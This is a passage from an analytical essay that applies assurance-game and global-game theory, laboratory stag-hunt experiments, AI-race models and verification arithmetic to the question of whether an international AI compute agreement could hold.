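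If the theory applied directly to a compute agreement with the payoffs 10, 8, 4 and 0, the agreement would fail because breach is risk-dominant, even if both governments were known to be willing to comply. But the argument works only if the states think it at least conceivable that the stakes make breaching best whatever the rival does, because the chain of doubts ultimately rests on that possibility.

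### Common knowledge

In the example, both states know they are in an assurance game, and each knows that the other knows. But they lack common knowledge, which also requires each to know that the other knows that it knows, and so on without end.

Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, published in 1989, shows how much difference the missing steps can make. In a version adapted to agreements, conditions are favourable with a probability of less than one half. Under favourable conditions, the two players have assurance payoffs with a required confidence above one half. Otherwise, breaching is best. Only player 1 learns whether conditions are favourable. If they are, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, which automatically confirms receipt. Player 1's computer then confirms the confirmation, and the exchange continues until a message gets lost. Each message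 has a 1% chance of getting lost, and each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

If player 2 has received nothing, conditions are almost certainly unfavourable, so he breaches. Suppose player 1 knows that conditions are good but has received no confirmation. Either his message was lost (a 1% probability) or it arrived and the reply was lost (0.99%), so the chance that player 2 never heard is slightly above 50%. Player 2 breaches if he never heard, so player 1 isn't confident enough to comply and breaches too. Player 2 can make the same calculation after sending one confirmation and hearing nothing back, and so can each of them after any number of messages. Even after 50 confirmations, neither complies. If an announcement had been made to both of them in the same room, compliance would have been an equilibrium.

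Rubinstein himself found it hard to imagine that real players would hold back after so many messages. Like the fear spiral, the result depends on people following very long chains of reasoning. It also fails if players need less than 50% confidence to comply. A player who needs only 40% can comply after sending one message and getting no reply, since there is a 49.75% chance that the message arrived.

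Public information can undo the selection in a global game in a similar way. Suppose both states have private estimates of x and also see a public report, much more accurate than those estimates, that puts x at 6. A state whose own estimate is 6.1 will mostly attribute the difference to its own error and expect its rival's estimate to be nearer 6, which favors compliance. It no longer thinks the rival is as likely to be more pessimistic than itself as less pessimistic, so the chain of doubts can stop. If the report is accurate enough, compliance and breakdown are both equilibria again. For a compute agreement with a required confidence of 60%, shared and trusted facts about the stakes would therefore make compliance possible where private assessments of equal quality would not, though breakdown would remain possible too.

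### What this changes about arms and deterrence

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, apply this theory to conflict. In their model, two groups choose each period whether to stay peaceful or launch a surprise attack. Each period of peace brings a payoff, and an attack by either side ends the game. Here, C is the value of lasting peace, T the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent, P the payoff when both attack at once, and S the payoff from being attacked while peaceful. Each side gets a slightly different estimate of the value of peace.

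If the value of peace is common knowledge, peace is sustainable whenever C is at least as large as T. P and S don't matter, because in a peaceful equilibrium nobody expects to be attacked. If each group instead has its own imperfect estimate of that value, however small the errors, peace between equally armed groups is sustainable only if C − T is larger than P − S. The fear of being attacked while keeping the peace then matters as much as the temptation to attack, even though an attack is very unlikely while peace holds.

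In one respect the result is less symmetrical than Carlsson and van Damme's. However valuable peace is in this model, a group that expects to be attacked does better by attacking, so mutual attack is always an equilibrium. The small errors can rule out peace but not war, because ruling out war would require some value of peace at which staying peaceful is always best.

The usual argument for deterrence doesn't always hold in the model. If both sides acquire more weapons, every kind of war becomes more destructive. Under common knowledge this always helps peace, because T falls, but with private readings it may not, because S may fall by more than T. For example, C = 10, T = 7, P = 4 and S = 2 give a required confidence of 40%. If new weapons lower T to 6, P to 3 and S to −3, an attack is less profitable than before, but the required confidence rises to 60% and peace is no longer risk-dominant.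 If the weapons are so destructive that T, P and S are −20, −21 and −22, striking first makes very little difference, and the required confidence falls to about 3%. These numbers are illustrative, but Chassang and Padro i Miquel prove under broad assumptions that weapons can be destabilising if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker, while extremely destructive weapons deter.

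They suggest that this may explain why many people credit nuclear weapons with preventing direct conflict in the Cold War, and why many blame semi-automatic weapons for fuelling civil wars in Africa. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the explanation against data on either case.

Under common knowledge, unequal strength can only make peace harder, because the stronger side gains more from attacking. With private readings, fear also matters, and unequal strength can make peace easier. The strong side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weak side would do about as badly whether or not it struck at the same time, so neither has much reason to strike out of fear. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to make an unprovoked attack unprofitable, because if its rival's T rises above C, peace is impossible however little either side fears an attack.

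The promise of outside intervention has the same double effect. A peacekeeping force that arrives late shortens the war for the attacker, which makes attacking more attractive, but it also limits what the victim loses. Under common knowledge only the effect on the attacker matters, so late intervention always makes peace harder to sustain. With private readings, Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that late intervention helps if the victim's position would otherwise get steadily worse compared with the attacker's. If the victim could recover and retaliate, only early intervention helps.

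### What people do in the laboratory

In a typical experiment, students sit at computers and choose between two options, without talking to each other and usually without knowing whom they are playing. The payoffs are points that determine how much money they receive. The option equivalent to complying is called stag and the one equivalent to breaching is called hare, though the students normally see only neutral labels. The experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows the required confidence exactly, whereas for governments it is never known exactly.

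Two early experiments had pessimistic results. In one, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) used a group version of the assurance game, in which each player chooses a level of effort and everybody's earnings depend on the lowest level anyone chooses. Players quickly settled on the lowest possible effort, the least risky choice. The groups had 14 to 16 members, and coordinating on high effort is much harder in large groups. If each of 14 other players has an independent 90% chance of choosing high effort, there is only a 23% chance that all of them will.

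Russell Cooper and colleagues (1992) had players choose between stag and hare in pairs. Each player earned 1,000 points if both chose stag, 800 for choosing hare whatever the other did, and nothing for choosing stag when the other chose hare. Stag was therefore the better choice only for a player who was more than 80% confident that the other would choose it too. Thirty subjects played 22 rounds without communicating, and the overwhelming majority of choices were hare. In other sessions, players could announce their intentions before choosing. When both could make an announcement, both ended up choosing stag, but when only one could, they often didn't.

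Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) then showed that the required confidence isn't the only thing that matters. They ran three games with the same required confidence of 80%, each with 64 subjects who played 75 rounds in groups of eight. The games differed in how much subjects lost by choosing wrongly. The table gives the share of subjects who chose stag, as Dal Bó and colleagues later calculated it. The figures in the top row also include 64 subjects from a later experiment that used an equivalent game.

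| C, T, P, S | Lost by trusting wrongly (P − S) | Lost by distrusting wrongly (C − T) | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 42, 12, 0 | 12 | 3 | 75% | 71% |
| 45, 40, 20, 0 | 20 | 5 | 70% | 55% |
| 45, 35, 40, 0 | 40 | 10 | 53% | 31% |

People were slow to abandon stag when a mistake lost them few points, but when it lost them many, they moved quickly to the choice that was better given what they had seen. The games also differ in how much more players earn from mutual stag than from mutual hare, which is 33 points in the top row and only 5 in the bottom one, so the experiment can't show that the points lost from mistakes were the only cause.

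Dal Bó and colleagues pooled data from eight experiments on pairs, including those by Cooper's and Battalio's teams, with 970 subjects and 18 combinations of the four payoffs. Subjects chose stag less often when the required confidence was higher, and this relationship became much stronger between the first round and the eighth. But results varied widely at the same level of required confidence. At 75%, everyone was choosing stag by the eighth round in some sessions, and nobody was in others. This may explain why Cooper and colleagues had concluded that "coordination failures always occur", while another team in the pool found that players chose stag more often than not. Some of the variation came from the experiments' design. Where the required confidence was 80%, stag was more common in experiments in which the same two people were likely to meet repeatedly.

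Most of the pooled experiments used required confidences between 67% and 80%, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new one with a wider range. Seventy undergraduates at Brown University played 16 games at once in each of 15 rounds, and never met the same partner twice. C was always 90 and P always 60, while T and S varied. Each subject was paid $35 per 100 points earned in one randomly chosen game. The table lists the games in order of required confidence.

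| T | S | Required confidence | Stag in round 1 | Stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 45 | 40 | 31% | 84% | 96% |
| 25 | 30 | 32% | 81% | 96% |
| 25 | 20 | 38% | 73% | 91% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 10 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 65 | 40 | 44% | 73% | 84% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 45 | 10 | 53% | 43% | 19% |
| 65 | 30 | 55% | 56% | 36% |
| 65 | 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
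| 65 | 10 | 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 85 | 30 | 86% | 51% | 21% |
| 85 | 20 | 89% | 39% | 11% |
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |

By the last round, subjects chose stag 80% of the time on average in the eight games where it was risk-dominant, and 22% of the time in the other eight. In the first round the averages were 74% and 47%, so much of the difference developed with experience. Lowering the required confidence increased cooperation considerably when it was already below one half, but had little effect when it stayed above one half.

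Risk dominance still gets individual games wrong. Only 40% of subjects chose stag in the last round of a game with a required confidence of 47%, while 50% did so in a game with a required confidence of 80%. Mistakes lose the fewest points in the second game (T = 85, S = 40), 20 for trusting wrongly and 5 for distrusting wrongly, which fits the pattern in Battalio's experiment. Results also varied widely between groups playing the same game. With T = 25 and S = 10, the share choosing stag rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

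To test whether the subjects' dislike of risk explained the departures from theory, Dal Bó and colleagues paid another 70 students in chances of winning $35 instead of in dollars. This method is designed to make people behave as if they were neutral towards risk. By the last round, these students' choices were no different from those of the subjects paid in dollars.

Context mattered more. Other subjects, who played only one game per round, chose stag much more often. With T = 65 and S = 20, the share choosing stag could rise to a high level over time, even though the required confidence was 62%. When 16 games were on the screen, subjects in the first round were more likely to choose stag in a game if the games next to it favoured stag. People seem to carry expectations between similar situations, which the theory leaves out. The subjects did not report what they expected their partners to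 do, so the data don't show whether those who chose hare in the easier games were pessimistic about their partners or weren't comparing payoffs in this way at all.

### History, and tests of global games

Identical groups diverge because their members have different experiences. If a few players happen to choose hare early on, the people they meet become more cautious, and the group drifts towards breakdown even though the payoffs did not make it inevitable. It is hard to measure how much a bad history matters, because a group with one may have had more cautious members to begin with. *How large looms the ghost of the past?* deals with this by assigning histories to players at random. It finds that precedent matters, but that studies in which groups make their own history exaggerate its effect, partly because people's attitudes to risk shape the history they get. Some of the distrust that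 follows a failed attempt at cooperation would therefore have existed anyway.

The evidence on global games is mixed. In 2004, Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels had groups of students decide whether to join a speculative attack on a currency, which pays only if enough of them take part. Some groups knew exactly how strong the economy was, while in others each member had a private estimate. In both conditions, most subjects attacked when the economy looked weaker than some threshold and held back otherwise, much as the theory predicts for private estimates. In theory, exact public information should allow several outcomes, but it didn't make the outcome noticeably harder to predict.

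*Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* describes the experimental support for this method of selection as strong, citing later work by Heinemann and others. *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* finds weaker support. It compares private uncertainty about the stakes with uncertainty about how many people are playing. Private uncertainty affected subjects' behaviour less, and their choices under it were further from the theoretical predictions. The evidence therefore supports the 50% threshold as a rough description of behaviour better than it supports the chain of doubts as an explanation.

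*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 317 stag-hunt scenarios based on AI risks, with each model playing against a copy of itself. The models cooperated 57% of the time on average, from 20% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 85% for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B. A government that used a model for advice might therefore get very different advice depending on which one it chose.

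### From students to governments

The differences between games are more informative than the rate of stag choices in any one game. Subjects from the same population chose stag far less often when only S was lower, which is good evidence that the fear of being exploited changes behaviour. But the results don't show that 20% of governments would comply with an agreement that required 62% confidence.

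The stakes are the most obvious difference. In the Brown experiment, the worst result in any game was 10 points, or $3.50, on top of $10 for turning up, so nobody could lose money. A government left behind in a military technology might expect to lose something it can never recover. The finding that attitudes to risk made no difference to students playing for $35 is weak evidence of how such a government would behave.

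Students also play many rounds, and the sharp divide at 50% appeared only after that practice, whereas governments may negotiate a major compute agreement only once. The first-round results may therefore be the better comparison, and in those rounds the required confidence predicted behaviour much less well. On the other hand, governments have dealt with each other for decades and can talk before they choose, while the experiments usually match anonymous strangers who can't communicate. Repeated contact was associated with more cooperation in the pooled data, but a long record of broken promises could reduce it.

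The subjects also know all four payoffs and that their partner has the same ones. A government has to estimate its own C, T, P and S, which its ministers may disagree about, and guess its rival's. An experimenter can ensure that subjects are in an assurance game by setting the payoffs, but whether two states are in one is an empirical question for any real agreement.

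## Is competition over advanced AI an assurance game?

States competing over advanced AI are in an assurance game if C is larger than T and P is larger than S, where complying means holding back and breaching means racing. Most writers think being left behind (S) is the worst outcome, so the dispute is mainly about whether a state would prefer shared restraint (C) to building the technology alone (T).

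Whether competition over advanced AI is an assurance game affects what an agreement has to do. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), a paper about competition between AI companies, points out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game. The reverse isn't true, because reassurance alone can solve an assurance game but not a prisoner's dilemma.

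### The argument that a race defeats itself

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human cognitive work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) responds to proposals of this kind. It considers artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, and grants two assumptions that advocates of a race need: that the first state to build ASI gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act mainly to protect their own survival. It then argues that anyone who accepts both assumptions should expect a race to end badly.

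They first argue that a race could lead to war. To give a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, ASI would have to undermine that power's ability to retaliate. A rival that foresaw this might attack the data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. A racing state could avoid this danger if its rival didn't understand what ASI meant, but then it would have no rival to race against. It could try to hide the project, but that is unlikely to work at the scale required. Or the rival might not attack because it expected to win, but that implies a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Espionage doesn't remove the danger, since a rival that can steal the research keeps pace, and one that can't has more reason to attack.

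Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of losing control of an ASI is greater if the military assumption is true, though they do not estimate how likely humans are to lose control. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its makers. A decisive lead also requires a leap in capability too sudden for others to match, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. They also argue that whoever directed the system would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as foreign ones, so an American project might destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

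These dangers affect the payoffs differently. The risk of being attacked falls mainly on a state that races, so it lowers T. Loss of control would harm everyone, so it lowers T, P and S. The effect of concentrated power is less clear. It would harm the country, but the officials who decide whether to race might be among those who gain the power. This danger also gives a government less reason for restraint if its country isn't a liberal democracy, and an assurance game requires both governments to prefer restraint.

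The argument covers only ASI that arrives suddenly. Katzke and Futerman expect that if capabilities improved gradually, rivals would keep up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

### The payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game, with a small payoff table. The numbers in the paper's text don't match its description.

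| | As printed | With T and S swapped |
|---|---|---|
| C (both comply) | 10 | 10 |
| T (breach against a compliant rival) | 0 | 2 |
| P (both breach) | 1 | 1 |
| S (comply against a violator) | 2 | 0 |
| Required confidence | none | 11% |

With the printed payoffs, a state whose rival breaches gets 2 by complying and only 1 by breaching too. Complying is best whatever the rival does, so no trust is needed. But Katzke and Futerman write that when one player defects, the other does better to defect as well. Swapping the payoffs for complying alone and breaching alone, which were probably transposed by mistake, gives the game they describe. A state then does better to comply if it thinks the probability that its rival will comply is above (1 − 0)/((10 − 2) + (1 − 0)), or one ninth.

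They also argue that an agreement could work with far from perfect verification, because a state needs less confidence in its rival's compliance as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. But Acharya and Ramsay's threshold implies that a wider gap reduces the confidence needed only if it also raises C − T or lowers P − S.

An example earlier in Katzke and Futerman's paper implies a threshold much higher than one ninth. The United States is about to develop ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government concerned with its own survival would go ahead. Let avoiding disaster be worth 1 and disaster 0, and assume that the United States would finish first if both countries built. Then C is 1, S is 0, and T and P are both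 0.9. The United States would need to be 90% confident that China will refrain, but it is only 80% confident, so it builds despite having assurance preferences and thinking that China will probably refrain.

If the dangers of war and concentrated power raised the chance that building ends in disaster from 10% to 40%, T and P would fall to 0.6 and the required confidence to 60%. Katzke and Futerman's optimism about verification therefore depends on how large these dangers are, which they do not quantify.

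### RAND's models

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a careful pace of development and an accelerated one. They assume that exactly one country will develop AGI. That country receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by an amount, here written K, that reflects the added risk of catastrophe.

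The expected advantage from accelerating alone, before counting the danger, is g = (0.5 − x)(A − B). In terms of an agreement to stay at the careful pace, the payoffs are

- C = (A + B)/2
- T = C + g − K
- P = C − K
- S = C − g − K.

If g is larger than K, then T is larger than C and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If K is larger, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of an assurance game. The model allows for both, despite the report's title.

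Since P − S equals g and C − T equals K − g, the required confidence is g/K. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, then g is 2. With K = 1, accelerating is best whatever the rival does. With K = 2.5, a country does better by keeping to the careful pace only if it is more than 80% confident that its rival will do the same. With K = 20, the threshold is 10%. Moderate trust is enough only when the shared danger is several times the expected advantage.

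In this model, compliance means developing AGI carefully, whereas for Katzke and Futerman it means not developing ASI at all. A compute agreement might aim for either, and C would depend on which. Abraham and colleagues also assume that it is as dangerous for one country to accelerate as for both to. If it were more dangerous for both to accelerate, P would be lower, and so would the required confidence.

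Their report then models development over many rounds, each with some chance of producing AGI. Countries also earn returns before AGI arrives, such as income from better commercial systems. If a country earns more of these returns by accelerating alone than under joint restraint, K must be larger than before to make restraint worthwhile. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and accelerating alone earns 0.2 more per round than joint restraint. If each country keeps the same pace until AGI arrives, the nine rounds expected to pass without AGI add 1.8 to the temptation to accelerate alone. K must then exceed 3.8 instead of 2.

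If countries can change their pace, the temptation may shrink instead. If one country's acceleration leads both to accelerate in every later round, the violator has an advantage for only one round. Leaving aside the returns along the way, K then has to exceed only g times the chance that AGI arrives in that round. With a 10% chance, the required K falls from 2 to 0.2. As in Balsgaard's repeated game, the prospect of a response restrains countries that would breach if they decided only once. This restraint weakens as AGI gets closer, because a violator becomes more likely to finish before its rival can respond.

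A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), is more pessimistic. It models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) and proliferation.

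Katzke and Futerman treat the danger of a pre-emptive attack as a reason not to start a race, while Root draws the opposite lesson. A threat to attack only a state that races lowers T and supports restraint. But if a state could be attacked while complying, because its rival mistakes its intentions or fears a hidden project, the threat also lowers S and raises the confidence the state needs that its rival will comply. In all three works, a large enough shared risk makes cooperation possible, but none of them measures that risk.

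### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review, ask how bad losing control of ASI would have to be before a moratorium served each state's own interest. Their model has a frontrunner and a laggard, which each choose to race or pause. The outcome depends on four variables:

- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and other resources.
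- The winner's advantage runs from 0, if a safe win by the rival is as good as one's own, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled ASI falls on both states and is measured against the benefit of a safe win, which is worth 1. It can be larger than 1. (This is also a shared cost of catastrophe, so K stands for it here too.)
- Technological uncertainty determines how reliably the better-placed state wins.

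Racing increases a state's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of such disasters. They keep the probability fixed and vary the severity of the catastrophe.

The worlds differ in which choices are stable. Both states race in Preemption, and both pause in Safe Harmony. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable.

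The Trust world is an assurance game for both states. Its cost is above each state's cooperation threshold, the cost above which that state would pause if its rival paused, so C is larger than T. Its cost is below each state's higher threshold, above which that state would pause even if its rival raced, so P is larger than S.

The paper's formulas give the boundaries for any set of assumptions. The table uses a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1, one of the cases that Roussel and colleagues plot. Racing has the same effect on a state's chances as adding 0.15 to its capability, so a rival could overcome a lead of 0.1 by racing alone.

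| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | K below 1.6 | K from 1.6 to 8.9 | never | K above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | K below 2.8 | K from 2.8 to 4.3 | never | K above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | K below 1.4 | never | K from 1.4 to 3.6 | K above 3.6 |

Trust requires that both states have assurance preferences and that a race is also stable. The range of catastrophe costs that produces it is widest when the states are equal and disappears once the gap between them reaches about 0.13. With a gap of 0.1 and K = 2, the frontrunner would pause if it could count on the laggard to pause, but the laggard would race even if the frontrunner paused. The frontrunner is a willing complier that knows it faces a committed violator, so both race.

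A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If the advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the cost at which two equal states enter the Trust world falls from 1.6 to 0.8. More uncertainty also makes pausing easier, because neither state can be sure it would win a race.

The required confidence varies widely within the Trust world. For equal states in the first row, it falls from 94% at K = 1.7 to 79% at K = 2, 48% at K = 3 and 20% at K = 5. A pause is easier to justify in the model than a permanent ban on ASI would be, because a pausing state can still win safely and a ban would remove that chance. Each equal state has a 50% chance of a safe win when both pause, and a state that pauses while its rival races still has an 18% chance.

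Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see catastrophe as more harmful. They cite a 2023 letter calling for a pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, the declaration on AI risks by 28 countries at Bletchley Park that year, and the AI safety institutes set up afterwards. This evidence shows wider concern, but it doesn't show that any government prefers mutual restraint to a lead of its own. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence on the other side, including the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, which stresses national leadership. Roussel and colleagues themselves conclude that competition still dominates.

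### How much catastrophe risk is enough

A simpler calculation shows what these models have in common. Let W be the value to a state of an uncontested lead in advanced AI, and let r be the probability that pursuing one ends in catastrophe. If catastrophe is worth 0, then

T = (1 − r)W.

C is larger than T when

r > 1 − C/W.

Below this level of risk, breaching is tempting even against a rival that is certain to comply. If W is 10 and C is 7, the threshold is r = 30%. The table uses these values, with P fixed at 3 and S at 0. All the payoffs in these examples are assumptions.

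| Catastrophe risk (r) | T | C − T | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | −1 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| 35% | 6.5 | 0.5 | 86% |
| 40% | 6 | 1 | 75% |
| 50% | 5 | 2 | 60% |
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 50% |
| 90% | 1 | 6 | 33% |

At a risk of 31%, where the race has only just become an assurance game, both states would rather keep an agreement than win the race, but each must be 97% sure that the other will keep it. Showing that AI competition is an assurance game is therefore not enough to show that an agreement would hold, because the risk must also be well above the level at which the race becomes one.

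In reality, P and S would also change with the risk. If two racing states each have an even chance of winning, and losing is worth nothing, P is 5(1 − r). The required confidence is then 87% at r = 35% and 40% at r = 60%, close to the table's figures. The switch to an assurance game still comes at r = 30%, because it depends only on C and T.

The value placed on catastrophe matters more. The formula treats catastrophe as no worse than being left behind, but a government might think extinction far worse than subordination to a rival. If catastrophe is worth −10 instead of 0, T becomes 10(1 − r) − 10r and the switch comes at r = 15%. At r = 35%, the required confidence falls from 86% to 43% if P − S is still 3. Two governments could agree on every technical question about AI and still face different games because they rank these two disasters differently.

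An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing are trapped in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but fear losing more than they fear ruin. It concludes that trust cannot stop the race, because everyone shares the danger while only the winner gets the prize. Fear of losing, however, explains only why a state would race against a rival that races. It affects S, not whether C exceeds T. If the technology had a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, again worth 0, a state would pursue it against a compliant rival only if mutual restraint were worth less than half as much as an uncontested lead. A government might think so if the prize is control of the world, and then the article is right. Otherwise, the suicide region is an assurance game in which each state expects the other to race.

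The same formula implies that safety research can make an agreement to stop the race harder to keep, even as it makes the race less dangerous. Better methods of control reduce r, which makes a lead safer to pursue and therefore more tempting. In the table, a fall in risk from 60% to 35% raises the required confidence from 50% to 86%, and at 20% no level of confidence is enough.

### When two governments judge the risk differently

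The analysis so far assumes that both states assign the same value to r. Abraham and colleagues also assume this and list differing perceptions as a limitation of their model, while Roussel and colleagues leave such differences to future work. Real governments rely on different experts and may disagree widely about the value of r.

With the payoffs in the table, a government that puts the risk of a race ending in catastrophe at 20% is a committed violator. It thinks a lead is worth that risk, and it need not be hostile or dishonest to think so. If its rival puts the risk at 60% and knows they disagree, the rival will race too, even though it thinks the race will probably end in catastrophe.

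Smaller disagreements about the risk can also make breach risk-dominant. If one government puts the risk at 60% and the other at 35%, both have assurance preferences, but the first needs to be 50% confident that the other will comply, and the second 86%. Breach is risk-dominant because these thresholds add up to more than 100%. The less alarmed government needs more reassurance because it gives up less by breaching. It may also be hard to reassure, since a rival that constantly warns of catastrophe could be trying to persuade it to slow down.

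Uncertainty about the rival's estimate of the risk can start a fear spiral. With these payoffs, a government that puts the risk at r will comply only if it is at least 30%/r confident that its rival will too. Suppose each government knows only that its rival's estimate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 20% and 60%. A quarter of possible rivals put the risk below 30% and will breach, so a government can be at most 75% confident that its rival will comply. That is enough only for governments that put the risk at 40% or higher. Half of possible rivals are below 40%, so confidence falls to 50%, which is enough only for a government at the very top of the range. The agreement collapses after two rounds of reasoning, although three quarters of possible governments prefer mutual restraint to a lead of their own.

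If estimates instead range from 20% to 100%, the spiral can stop. Committed violators are one eighth of possible rivals, and another eighth breach out of fear. In one equilibrium, everyone who puts the risk above 40% complies, but there is another in which everyone breaches. The average estimate is higher, but it also matters that more governments are far above the threshold, since they can tolerate considerable doubt.

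If both governments study the same systems, their views will probably be closer than these calculations assume, and a joint scientific assessment could bring them closer still. That would reduce each government's fear that its rival is unexpectedly optimistic about the risk, but would not necessarily help the agreement. If the joint assessment put the risk at 60%, each government would still need 50% confidence that the other would comply, and if it put the risk at 25%, both would have a reason to breach.

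## How does verification change the confidence a compute agreement needs?

When two governments would each rather lead than have both hold back, reassurance can't help, but inspections can, because a government has less to gain from cheating if it expects its rival to catch it.

Fetter (1998), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, calls an agreement verifiable if the parties can detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. By this standard, a party must discover a rival's secret data centre soon enough to act, and the action must work. The response window is the time the party has to do this after a secret breach begins. If it doesn't find and answer the breach within the window, the breach is a breakout. The detection probability, q, is the chance that it finds the breach within the window.

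### What detection does to the payoffs

Suppose one state breaches while its rival complies. With probability q, the rival finds out in time and resumes its own development. Both are then racing, and each gets P. Otherwise the violator gets T and the state that complied gets S. On average, the payoffs from a one-sided breach become

T′ = (1 − q)T + qP for the violator, and

S′ = (1 − q)S + qP for the state that complied.

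C stays the same if there are no false alarms, and P stays the same because both states are already racing. The two differences that set the required confidence are now

P − S′ = (1 − q)(P − S) and

C − T′ = (C − P) − (1 − q)(T − P).

Complying is therefore worthwhile if the probability of the rival's compliance is at least

(1 − q)(P − S) / [(C − P) − (1 − q)(T − P) + (1 − q)(P − S)],

as long as C is larger than T′. With the payoffs 10, 8, 4 and 0, a detection probability of 50% lowers T from 8 to 6 and raises S from 0 to 2. A state that wrongly trusts its rival then loses 2 instead of 4, and one that wrongly distrusts it loses 4 instead of 2. The required confidence falls from 67% to 33%. Either change alone would have lowered it only to 50%.

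| Detection probability | Required confidence if S = 0 | Required confidence if S = −12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 89% |
| 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 75% | 17% | 44% |
| 90% | 7% | 22% |

If being left behind would be catastrophic for a state, it needs a 50% chance that cheating would be detected to be as willing to comply as the other state is without verification. Two officials can therefore agree about what inspectors would find and still disagree about whether that is enough. According to the preface to Krass's 1985 book on verification, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, disputes over verification often hide a dispute over whether arms control is desirable at all.

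If T is larger than C, the states start in a prisoner's dilemma. Detection turns it into an assurance game once the detection probability q exceeds (T − C)/(T − P), which is the gain from cheating divided by what a violator loses if its rival catches it. This threshold doesn't depend on S, so a state's fear of being left behind doesn't change it, but that fear does affect how much confidence the state needs once q is above the threshold.

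The formula uses q both for the chance that the rival finds this state's breach, which affects T′, and for the chance that this state finds the rival's, which affects S′. If only one state can see into the other's facilities, and has a 50% chance of finding a breach, then with the payoffs 10, 8, 4 and 0 both states need 50% confidence. The state that can see risks less by complying, and the other gains less by cheating. But if T is larger than C, a state that its rival cannot observe will want to cheat however well it can observe the rival. A government in that position needs its rival's inspectors to be effective, because otherwise the rival has no reason to believe its promise.

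A state can still openly abandon an agreement that relies on verification. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on security features built into AI chips, acknowledges that states could suddenly defect from such an agreement. It argues that the agreement would probably still be more stable, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead. In the formula, the rival detects an open breach at once, so the defector gets P instead of T.

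### Gan's model of a verified pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a model of a mutual pause to study how much detection an AI agreement would need and whether the parties would pay for it. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to stop advancing AI capabilities while continuing safety research. Gan writes R for the payoff called P here.

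He builds each payoff from a few assumed quantities. Survival is worth 1 to a country and strategic control is worth 4, which the two would expect to split equally unless one of them breaks out. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then

- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
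- P = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Since T is larger than C, the game without monitoring is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race.

The leader can propose a level of monitoring, which the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides whether to pause or secretly advance. The level of monitoring, m, is the rate at which inspectors would find a breach, in findings per month. If the response window is w months long, the detection probability is

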